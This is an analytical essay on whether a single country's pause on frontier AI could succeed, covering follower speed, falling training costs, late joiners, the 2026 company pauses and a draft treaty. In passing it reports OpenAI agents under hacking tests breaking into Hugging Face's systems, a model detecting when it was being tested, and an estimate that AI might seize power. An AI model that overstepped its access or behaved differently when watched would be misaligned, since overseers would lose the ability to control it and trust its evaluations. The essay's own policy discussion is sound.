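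Impressions of who is ahead can also change quickly. Policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, but in July Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the leading American models in one set of coding tests. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much weaker than those models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a model that is months behind can already be dangerous.

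A government that wants to pause only while it stays ahead must measure its lead, but agreeing on how large a lead is enough may be harder. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that any slowdown in democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that anxiety about China, much of it based on misleading evidence, could make "get ahead first" a permanent argument against slowing down. If so, a larger lead would not make a pause more likely.

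The model suggests that officials should worry at least as much about the follower's speed as about the size of the lead. With *D* at 12 and *r* at 0.5, the follower reaches the threshold at month 28 if the lead is two months and at month 40 if it is eight. But if *r* turns out to be 1, the follower reaches it at month 20 even with an eight-month lead. Tests of published models can narrow the estimate of the lead, but they give only indirect evidence of how fast a follower would move once the leader had stopped.

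### What sets the follower's speed

If the gap between two developers stays about the same size, they are moving at about the same speed. Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models has grown from three months to four. According to The Decoder, the British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The gap grew in one estimate and shrank in the other, but both imply that the followers have recently moved at close to the leaders' pace, so that *r* is near 1.

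80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. One explanation is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. An analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the difference in computing power alone would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap (described in Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). The size of this effect is uncertain because several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, and researchers cannot easily separate its effect from that of good engineering.

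Distillation can take a follower up to the leader's level but not much beyond it, and once the leader has paused, there is no better model to copy. The follower therefore moves at one speed up to the frozen frontier and at another beyond it. Suppose it closes the four-month gap at *r* = 1 and continues at *r* = 0.5. It draws level at month 4 and reaches the threshold at month 28, compared with month 16 if it had kept its first speed. If its second speed is only 0.25, it reaches the threshold at month 52.

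Four months into the pause, a leader would see that its rival had caught up quickly, and would probably assume that the rapid progress would continue. The leader might then end the pause just as the rival was about to slow down.

Published research helps a follower both before and after it reaches the frontier. If the leader's scientists develop and publish more efficient training methods during the pause, they raise *r* even though nobody at home uses the methods. Scientists can also join laboratories in follower states. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for laboratories in countries without one, often without leaving home, and that those countries' governments would encourage investment to leap ahead. Her prediction is plausible where researchers can work remotely, although a country could make such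 work illegal for its own citizens.

Stealing weights reduces the leader's lead but doesn't make the follower work faster. A follower that copies the leader's best model at the start of the pause sets *L* to zero and, at *r* = 0.5, reaches the threshold at month 24 instead of month 32. It still has to do the remaining 12 months of work itself. Open weights give the same help to every country, including those with little or no AI industry. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, so any government with enough chips could have started from that model. A pause that stops companies from training new models but lets them publish existing ones would therefore be undone sooner.

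Hardware probably limits a follower most once it has nothing left to copy. Chip export controls are the main way a leader can lower *r* from outside. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that one developer postponed its releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries. It also reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months if better defences against distillation also hold Chinese developers back. During a pause, the leader's companies would own many chips that they could no longer use for training. If they rented these to foreign developers, the pause itself would speed up the follower.

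The follower's speed might also rise as it approaches the threshold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from a Californian nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt, lists as an open question whether AI systems will automate AI research and so advance very quickly without new kinds of chips. If that happened after the follower had passed the frozen frontier, the remaining progress to the threshold could take weeks rather than the months the model predicts. Assuming a constant *r* would then make the pause look safer than it was.

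### States that become able later

Even a pause joined by every capable state has to deal with states that become capable later. Suppose building a dangerous system costs 100 times what a state can spend, and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year. The state can afford it after ln(100)/ln(*f*) years.

| The cost falls each year by a factor of | Years until the state can afford it |
|---|---|
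| 1.5 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 |

A state that starts with a tenth of the money needed takes half as long. As the cost falls, more states can afford the technology each year. This worsens the unilateralist's curse, because any one of them could decide to develop it.

The cost of training an AI model of a given quality falls because chips get cheaper and because developers learn to train with less computing. Matthew Barnett (2023; not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the two together would defeat any long pause not enforced by something like a world government. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, an international ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would lose its effect in about a decade, even if training methods never improved. But he also cites an estimate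 that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, the ban would lose its effect in about two years.

More recent estimates for language models are similar, and just as uncertain. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing needed to reach a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012, a nearly threefold fall each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months implies an annual fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the fall was about fourfold. When cheaper chips are included, a sixfold annual fall in cost is fast but not absurd.

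Supporters of a pause can reply that it would also slow the fall in cost. The paused companies employ many of the people who make training more efficient, and they pay for the large experiments that show which ideas work. If a pause reduced the annual fall from threefold to twofold, the state in the example would need 6.6 years instead of 4.2. Matthew Barnett doubts the effect would be large, because he thinks progress in training methods comes mostly from small experiments and shared papers. Astral Codex Ten agrees that the effect on methods might be very slight, and adds that a pause would not slow hardware at all.

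The claim about hardware seems too strong. AI companies now buy so many chips that a long halt to training would probably reduce investment in better ones, although people would still need chips to run existing models. Some newer evidence on training methods favours the supporters of a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the measured gain since 2012 came from changes that help mainly in very large training runs, and that the cost of training small models had fallen much more slowly. A poor state, or a group working in secret, would then benefit less from falling costs than the averages suggest. But nobody has seen how fast methods improve when the largest developers stop, so any figure for the slowdown is a guess.

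Falling costs also affect how governments would enforce a pause. Most proposals limit the amount of computing that a developer may use, because large collections of chips are fairly easy to find. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a fixed limit allows steadily more capable models. To hold capability constant, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year, which would bring it to a hundredth of its original level after 4.2 years. For this reason, Barnett and Scher expect monitoring to cover more chips over time. Eventually the limit would apply to equipment that ordinary businesses and universities own, and compliance would become much harder to check and much less popular.

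These figures imply that a pause would be temporary, but it could still be useful. Four years might be long enough to make the technology safe or to set up better controls. A pause also allows time to recruit states before they can build the technology, which matters even for countries whose bans make no difference today. A government that cannot afford advanced AI gives up little by promising not to build it, and may welcome help with its existing industries in return. Once it has a laboratory and a promising project, it will ask for far more.

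### The reward for waiting

A state may delay joining a pause on purpose. If the pause lets each state keep the capabilities it has on the day it joins, a follower gains *r* months of progress for each month it stays outside. Suppose that a month of progress is worth 3 to the follower, and that staying outside costs it 2 a month in lost trade. If *r* = 1, a month's delay gains the follower 3 and loses it 2, so it waits. If *r* = 0.5, the delay gains it only 1.5, so it joins at once. Measures that slow a follower's progress therefore give it a reason to join earlier. Penalties for staying outside, which some draft treaties on AI include, do the same.

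Governments have behaved this way over nuclear tests. The Soviet Union announced its halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. France and China both completed their last tests in 1996, months before they signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They had little reason to sign before finishing, since they could keep what they learned from the tests. A few months' delay did little damage because each country had only a few tests left. When a technology is improving quickly, the last few months before a state joins may be the most dangerous.

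One remedy is a cut-off date, after which states get no recognition for new capabilities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a 1967 cut-off, but it has also helped to keep India, Pakistan and Israel out. A strict cut-off gives states less reason to delay joining, but it also gives a state that has delayed anyway less reason to join. A lenient rule brings that state in but encourages others to delay.

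A cut-off for AI would be especially hard to enforce. South Africa could dismantle its bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium, but a state that deleted an AI model could keep a copy on a few storage drives, and its researchers would still know how to build another. Members could instead limit a late joiner's future work by requiring it to hand over or shut down the chips it had used for training, which inspectors could count.

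Alternatively, the leader could announce that it will resume on a certain date unless the follower has joined. If both prefer a joint pause to a race, as in an assurance game, the follower has good reason to join in time. The follower will probably wait until the last moment, so the date should be no later than the month it catches up. In the example with *r* = 0.5, a deadline at month 8 would get the follower to join without advancing the frontier.

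A leader that paused while a follower caught up would lose its lead, but the follower might be more willing to stop once the two were equal. A state that is behind may see a pause as a way to keep it behind. The Soviet Union agreed to the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up with the United States in the number of launchers. However, the leader's threat to resume has to be believable, and it exposes the leader to pressure at home. Belrose argued that progress in countries outside a pause would set a deadline for ending it, and that politicians would want to lift it as soon as those countries began to catch up. The leader might then resume before its own deadline, even if the follower had been about to join.

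### Where late joining does and does not matter

In the model, a follower that joins before month *L*/*r* does not move the frontier. If it joins after month (*L* + *D*)/*r*, it has already crossed the threshold and the pause has failed. If it joins between those dates, the pause still holds but with less room for error. If the follower in the example moves at *r* = 1 and joins at month 12, the frontier is only 4 months short of the threshold instead of 12, and a single violation by any member could cross it. The outcome also depends on several conditions besides the date.

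| | Late joining is mostly harmless if | Late joining defeats the pause if |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The newcomer is still behind the frozen frontier | The newcomer has already passed the danger threshold |
| Kind of harm | Harm builds up gradually with use | A single success could cause a catastrophe |
| The newcomer's gains | It can give them up in a way that others can check | It can hide them or rebuild them from memory |
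| The leader's reaction | It stays paused even when overtaken | It resumes, and the others follow |
| Terms of entry | Waiting costs more than it gains | Each newcomer keeps whatever it has built |
| Future entrants | They join before they can afford the technology | They become capable faster than the pause recruits them |

Late joining did limited damage in some of the older cases because the total harm depended on how much of the activity took place, so restraint by some states still reduced it. France and China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after the other nuclear powers agreed to stop in 1963, but they tested far less often than those powers had, so most of the treaty's benefit survived. Similarly, a country that bans heritable genome editing ten years after its neighbours allows some births of edited children in the meantime, but its neighbours' bans still prevent others.

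If advanced AI is dangerous mainly because one uncontrolled system could do irreversible harm anywhere, it belongs in the right-hand column of that row. Countries might also join too late. If the leader paused with a lead of four to eight months and a follower kept up its pace, other countries would have only those months to join before the follower caught up and began to advance the frontier. The Council of Europe's protocol on cloning opened for signature in January 1998 and took more than three years to enter into force, even though hardly any members opposed it in principle. Barnett and Scher conclude that a large American lead might allow the United States to pause alone for a short time and negotiate, but that with a small lead the pause would have to include China from the start.

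## What could one country's pause on AI achieve?

No country has halted work on *frontier* AI (the most capable models of the day), so nobody knows how rival countries would respond if one did. The closest evidence comes from industries that one country restricted while others did not, and from AI companies that suspended some of their work in 2026.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Regulators can order a dangerous model off the European market, but the Act mostly does not regulate research before release.

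In the United States, no federal law requires developers to get permission before training a model. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The White House reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies in September 2026. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord encourages companies to let outside evaluators work inside them.

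Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

None of these laws halts frontier development, and most apply only when a company releases a model. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Some members of Congress want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. Another bill, by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would ban building new AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports, according to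 Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the bill. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

### Tax havens or nuclear reactors?

In a 2023 online debate about whether national rules could hold AI back for long, Matthew Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end, partly because nobody can prove that an AI system is safe (*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*). A national pause can last longer than first planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that turned into a permanent phase-out.

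Barnett doubted that countries could keep such a pause going. Governments share an interest in taxing capital, yet any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the rest, and tax havens have survived repeated attempts to eliminate them. A country that kept developing AI while others paused could gain far more than a tax haven does. Barnett also estimated, from the computing power of the human brain, that training human-level AI might eventually take as much computing as about $1 million bought in 2023. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need something like a world government, with very intrusive surveillance.

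Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that ordinary national regulation has stopped whole industries. In 1973 American officials forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. American utilities never finished a reactor begun between 1978 and 2013. Heninger blames safety regulators, who kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much to build.

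He gives good evidence of what a country can do to its own industry, though regulation was only part of the cause of the decline in nuclear power. Utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. His evidence about the effect on other countries is weaker. France went on to build enough reactors to supply most of its electricity, and China has started up more than fifty since 1991.

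Heninger replies that other countries copied reactors but did not improve them much. They still build designs from before 1970, and two of China's experimental reactors follow American and German ones that ran in the 1960s. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, it rarely reappears abroad. If AI worked this way, an American halt would let other countries catch up with today's models but would leave almost nobody to improve on them.

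Heninger's argument was more plausible for AI in 2023 than it is now. China already has a cluster, with models only months behind the best American ones, so researchers and investors would not have to build one from scratch. The argument may still apply in part, because some Chinese progress comes from copying American models and would slow once the Americans stopped. It applies much better to countries that lack both the chips and the engineers.

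The tax haven comparison has problems too. A small island can become a tax haven by changing its laws, but it cannot train a frontier model without huge numbers of chips, which only a few companies can make. A tax haven also loses nothing when other governments collect less revenue, whereas a country that lets a company build uncontrollable AI would suffer the catastrophe too. Barnett's comparison fits a government that does not believe in the danger or thinks its own developers can avoid it, but it leaves out the main reason a government that is afraid of AI would stop.

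Two of Heninger's precedents, human cloning and gene editing, are poor ones for AI. Governments gave up almost nothing by banning cloning, whereas AI companies can already show investors a return. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Armed forces can use models that are good at hacking, and a rival that has them is a threat in a way that a rival with reactors or clones is not. In 2023 Heninger could argue that officials had no way to tell the promises made for AI from the hype around other technologies, but few officials can be that doubtful now.

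A better precedent on his list is the *human challenge trial*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials could save many lives in a pandemic, yet regulators have nearly ended them. This shows that a restriction can last even when lifting it would bring a large economic return. But a country that forgoes challenge trials doesn't become vulnerable to one that runs them, so the precedent is weak evidence about military rivalry.

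Barnett and Heninger disagree less than they first seem to. Barnett's doubts are about pauses lasting more than a few decades, and Heninger says most of his historical evidence is for pauses of about fifty years. Neither answers the more urgent question of whether one country could stop for a year or two while the other leading country continues.

### The case for stopping first

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher give two reasons for a country to halt its own AI development before it has an agreement with others. The halt gives countries more time to negotiate, and it is a *costly signal*, meaning an action a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said.

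Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the United States sincerely wants both countries to stop, and a 70% chance that it only wants China to. They learn nothing from a speech about the dangers of AI, because either kind of American government might give one. But suppose a sincere government has a 50% chance of halting first, and an insincere one has only a 5% chance. If the Americans halt, the chance that they are sincere rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035), or 81%. The signal works only if Chinese officials can see that the halt is real. Halting first also has a drawback that Hoel identified in pollution talks, which is that a country that has already stopped has less to offer in return for concessions.

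A national halt would also end the race among a country's own companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every company and every country paused (transcript in Shapira, *Special Report*). A player in an assurance game would answer the same way. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that such companies carry on because each week that one holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A law that binds all American developers would remove this pressure at home, even if it did nothing about China.

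The time gained from a pause is valuable only if people can use it to make AI safer. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that they could not, because research on *alignment* (making AI systems act as people intend) is almost inseparable from research that makes AI more capable. She noted that before 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and mostly worked on theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic agrees that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, comparing the study of that year's models to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he thinks current models are worth studying at length, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Belrose's objection is therefore much weaker now, as long as a pause lets researchers keep working with existing models.

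Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, adds that a country may need practice at slowing down. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance needed to do so later. He estimates about a 50% chance that AI systems would seize power if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. A government that had never stopped a training run would have to write rules, find inspectors and face its first lawsuits during an emergency.

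### The case against stopping alone

The main objection is that a pause uses up the country's lead over its rivals. The country then has less room to slow down later, when its models are most dangerous, so supporters of a late pause object to an early one.

A pause by one country also favours developers elsewhere who keep going. One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* wrote that a halt by a single company or country is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. Suppose an American developer has a 10% chance of losing control of the first dangerous system, and a foreign rival has a 30% chance. If an American pause lets the rival get there first, the extra time has to cut the rival's risk by two thirds, to 10%, to keep the overall risk from rising. If both developers start with a 30% risk, any reduction makes the pause worthwhile.

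The argument therefore depends on how much more careful the country that pauses is, and every developer tends to consider itself careful. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, Marcus accuses Anthropic of using the danger from less cautious developers as an excuse to rush ahead while talking about a pause it will probably never take. A company could make this argument indefinitely, since some other developer will always be less careful. The argument could still be right, but a government that hears it from a developer should ask for evidence that the developer is safer.

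Another fear is that AI development would never restart. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, that investors are easily scared, and that a pause would probably bring a long slump. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of an extremely long stop is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Germany's closure of its reactors supports the first view, and the American funding pause on dangerous virus experiments, which ended after three years, supports the second. But if investment is the main force behind AI, an American pause might also scare off investors abroad and slow America's rivals, making them less likely to take the lead.

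Much of the public argument skips these questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. A lone pause needs a different defence from a joint one. The supporter admits that China might refuse to join or might cheat, but the opponent never discusses either possibility.

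### The dispute of autumn 2026

A more careful version of the debate began on 31 October 2026, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against SURA*, an essay against stopping alone. Alexander (2026) divides strategies for surviving advanced AI into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. Plan C applies if governments fail to agree on one. Under it, the companies that take alignment most seriously would stay as far ahead as possible, stop together at the last moment, and use their lead to make their AI safe before the others caught up.

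Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks people should keep Plan C ready. He objects to a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which has no plan for what happens if the race continues. As he describes it, SURA requires safety-minded companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do, their safety-minded employees to quit, and a safety-minded country to ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects others to carry on. He argues that this sacrifices Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A.

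Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that a global pause may well not happen and that much of the hope then lies with the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks people who quit while raising the alarm help, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build the dangerous system anyway. He also doubts that modest steps towards stopping would damage Plan C, though a complete withdrawal by every careful company might.

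Whether a country should save its lead for Plan C depends heavily on how likely the plan is to work. In an exchange that Zvi reprints, Alexander said that a really good version would have a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum on which Alexander's essay appeared, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, Plan C will probably fail, and a country loses little by using some of its lead earlier for a chance of a joint pause.

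Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a conditional company pause. A leading company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, but would resume training if the others did not stop. It would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It could define the pause to suit its own teams at first, then adapt the definition as others joined.

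The leading country risks less if it pauses for a fixed period and continues only if its rivals join. Suppose it gains 20 from a joint pause and loses 2 by stopping alone for three months. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the rivals join is above 2/22, or about 9%. If the pause has no end date and the leader could lose 10, that chance has to be above 10/30, or about 33%. However, a deadline works only on a rival that would rather stop together, because one that wants to win will use the three months to catch up.

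Each company could instead promise to stop if the others do, and would not have to give anything up until they agreed. Irving argues that such promises aren't necessarily easier to get than the pause he proposes, because the companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, which they seldom do. His plan has some of the same problem, because a company that has paused must judge whether the others have followed before it decides to resume.

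In late November Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacked Plan C on different grounds. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that it amounts to open nationalism about AI, since in both cases people who think of themselves as the good side speed up to stay ahead of the bad side. He would judge a strategy by what happens if everyone adopts it. Alexander replies, as quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. That is a fair defence of his motives, but if American and Chinese leaders each adopted Plan C for their own country, both would race until the last moment, and each would rely on being ahead when it came.

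Irving's plan is for a company, and much of the rest of the dispute is about companies and their staff, so the conclusions do not transfer directly to states. The table's estimates of the lead are Amodei's, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

| | One company stops | One country stops all its companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries on | Rivals at home and abroad | Developers abroad |
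| The lead it can spend | Rarely more than a few months | For the United States, rarely more than 6 to 12 months over China |
| Where its researchers can go | To a rival in the same city | Abroad, or to remote work that the law could forbid |
| Who can restart the work | Its managers, at any time | The legislature, or officials acting under its law |
| What it can offer a foreign government | Very little | A matching national limit, and changes to trade rules |

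If a country pauses AI, no higher authority can make its rivals abroad stop too, the way a national law can stop a careful company's rivals at home. Alexander thinks it would be rare for the American government to take alignment very seriously while China's does not, but that is the case in which the United States would have to decide whether to stop alone.

A country could adapt Irving's conditional pause. For example, Congress could pass a law halting AI training that expires after six months unless the president certifies that China has adopted a matching halt. Because training would restart by default, the American threat to resume would be more believable than a minister's promise. But the president would need a way to know what Chinese laboratories were doing.

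### What happened when companies paused

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several pauses followed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios describe the company's August pauses, and the Associated Press describes OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's summer pause.

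| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests by outside evaluators, and riskier kinds of training exercise | Several weeks for the exercises |
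| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions | From late September, until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic | *Pretraining* of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from data | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 |

These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work for weeks without collapsing, but not that its rivals will follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in the summer, but each had its own incidents to deal with, and there is no documented case of a company halting training because a rival had. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, says that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, Google kept releasing models, though it might have slowed the training of the next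 ones.

OpenAI paused to repair its own security and did not ask other companies to pause too. The August pauses ended with the release of a new model, Astra. Rodriguez reports that safety testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and had told OpenAI they could not say whether it was safe. A pause with no standard for ending it may delay a dangerous model without making it safer.

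Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether others follow an example, because Amodei announced it publicly and said that no incident had caused it. He called six weeks "very substantial". If rivals keep up their pace, six weeks is nearly half of the lead over one that is three months behind, and between 12% and 23% of the lead over a Chinese developer that is six to twelve months behind. Anthropic loses somewhat less than this because its smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News.

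Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and planned to move more than a hundred others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The article adds that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Hours after his announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become, but UA.News does not report a matching delay. By early December, rivals had had only a few days to respond, so the lack of a reported delay proves little about whether they would follow.

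### Slowing down while China continues

Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that it has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He wants American law to slow development instead. Regulators could block the training of a model that crossed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

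The waiting period would matter most if AI came to do most of the work of building its successors. If a company produces a new generation of models every four months, a 90-day wait that adds three months to each cycle would cut the number of generations a year from 3 to 1.7. If automation shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would cut the number from 12 to 3. These figures overstate the effect, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

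A leader that slows down can lose less of its lead than one that stops, depending on the follower's speed. In the earlier example, the leader is 4 months ahead and 12 months from the danger threshold. If the follower moves at half the leader's old pace, the leader can also drop to half speed and keep its 4-month lead, reaching the threshold at month 24 instead of month 12. But if the follower moves at the leader's full old pace, a leader at half speed loses its lead by month 8. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres, presumably for this reason. If those measures slow China down, American companies can slow down by the same amount without losing their lead.

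His plan has critics on both sides. Casar replied that the country must ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objecting that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the regulators honest and that rules for large laboratories let established companies shut out newcomers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing itself, even if it also spreads good practices. He notes that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example without being in the lead. If so, Anthropic could slow down further and keep most of its influence.

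President Trump has rejected even a slowdown. In September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. But his government has accepted some restraint. It has agreed to talks with China, and Free Beacon reports that over the summer he moved from a hands-off policy to limiting the release of models because they could threaten computer security. Those limits, like most existing AI laws, do not restrict training.

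Public opinion may push the other way, since Rodriguez says two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. But unless Trump changes his mind, Congress could impose a halt before January 2029 only by overriding his veto, which requires a two-thirds majority in both houses.

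## What would a treaty on AI add?

A treaty could hold a country's rivals to the same limits that a national halt puts on its own developers, and let the country check that its rivals were complying. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that produced *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published a complete draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

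The draft aims to stop anyone from building *artificial superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until they can do so safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues argue that a single system built anywhere could cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt. The draft's terms are therefore stricter than those of most arms treaties.

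### What the draft would restrict

The main limit is on the total number of calculations a developer may use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so their draft limits the number of calculations used in training. The limit is low enough to stop companies from repeating training runs they had already done by 2025, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10²³ calculations to train them further. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and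 self-driving cars.

Countries would also have to gather their AI chips where inspectors could watch them. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips, list them and move them to declared sites. The owners would keep the chips and could still run existing models on them.

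The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s need about a week to do 10²² calculations and two years to do 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily train a banned model. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in eight months after one year of progress, and in 27 days after three years.

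For this reason, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

### Why it starts with two countries

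The United States and China do most of the world's frontier AI development, so an agreement without either would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, another would probably catch up within a couple of years, which would give them some time to bring other countries into the agreement.

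The United States and China would form an executive council, which could admit other members later. Each could veto any decision, but together they could amend the treaty for everyone. A technical director could change a training limit immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. These powers suit a technology that changes quickly. However, France or India would promise to follow rules that the United States and China could rewrite without them. The Montreal Protocol's members can also tighten some limits without unanimous consent, but two countries could not do it alone.

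Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as part of its territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement for AI.

### What would happen to countries that refused

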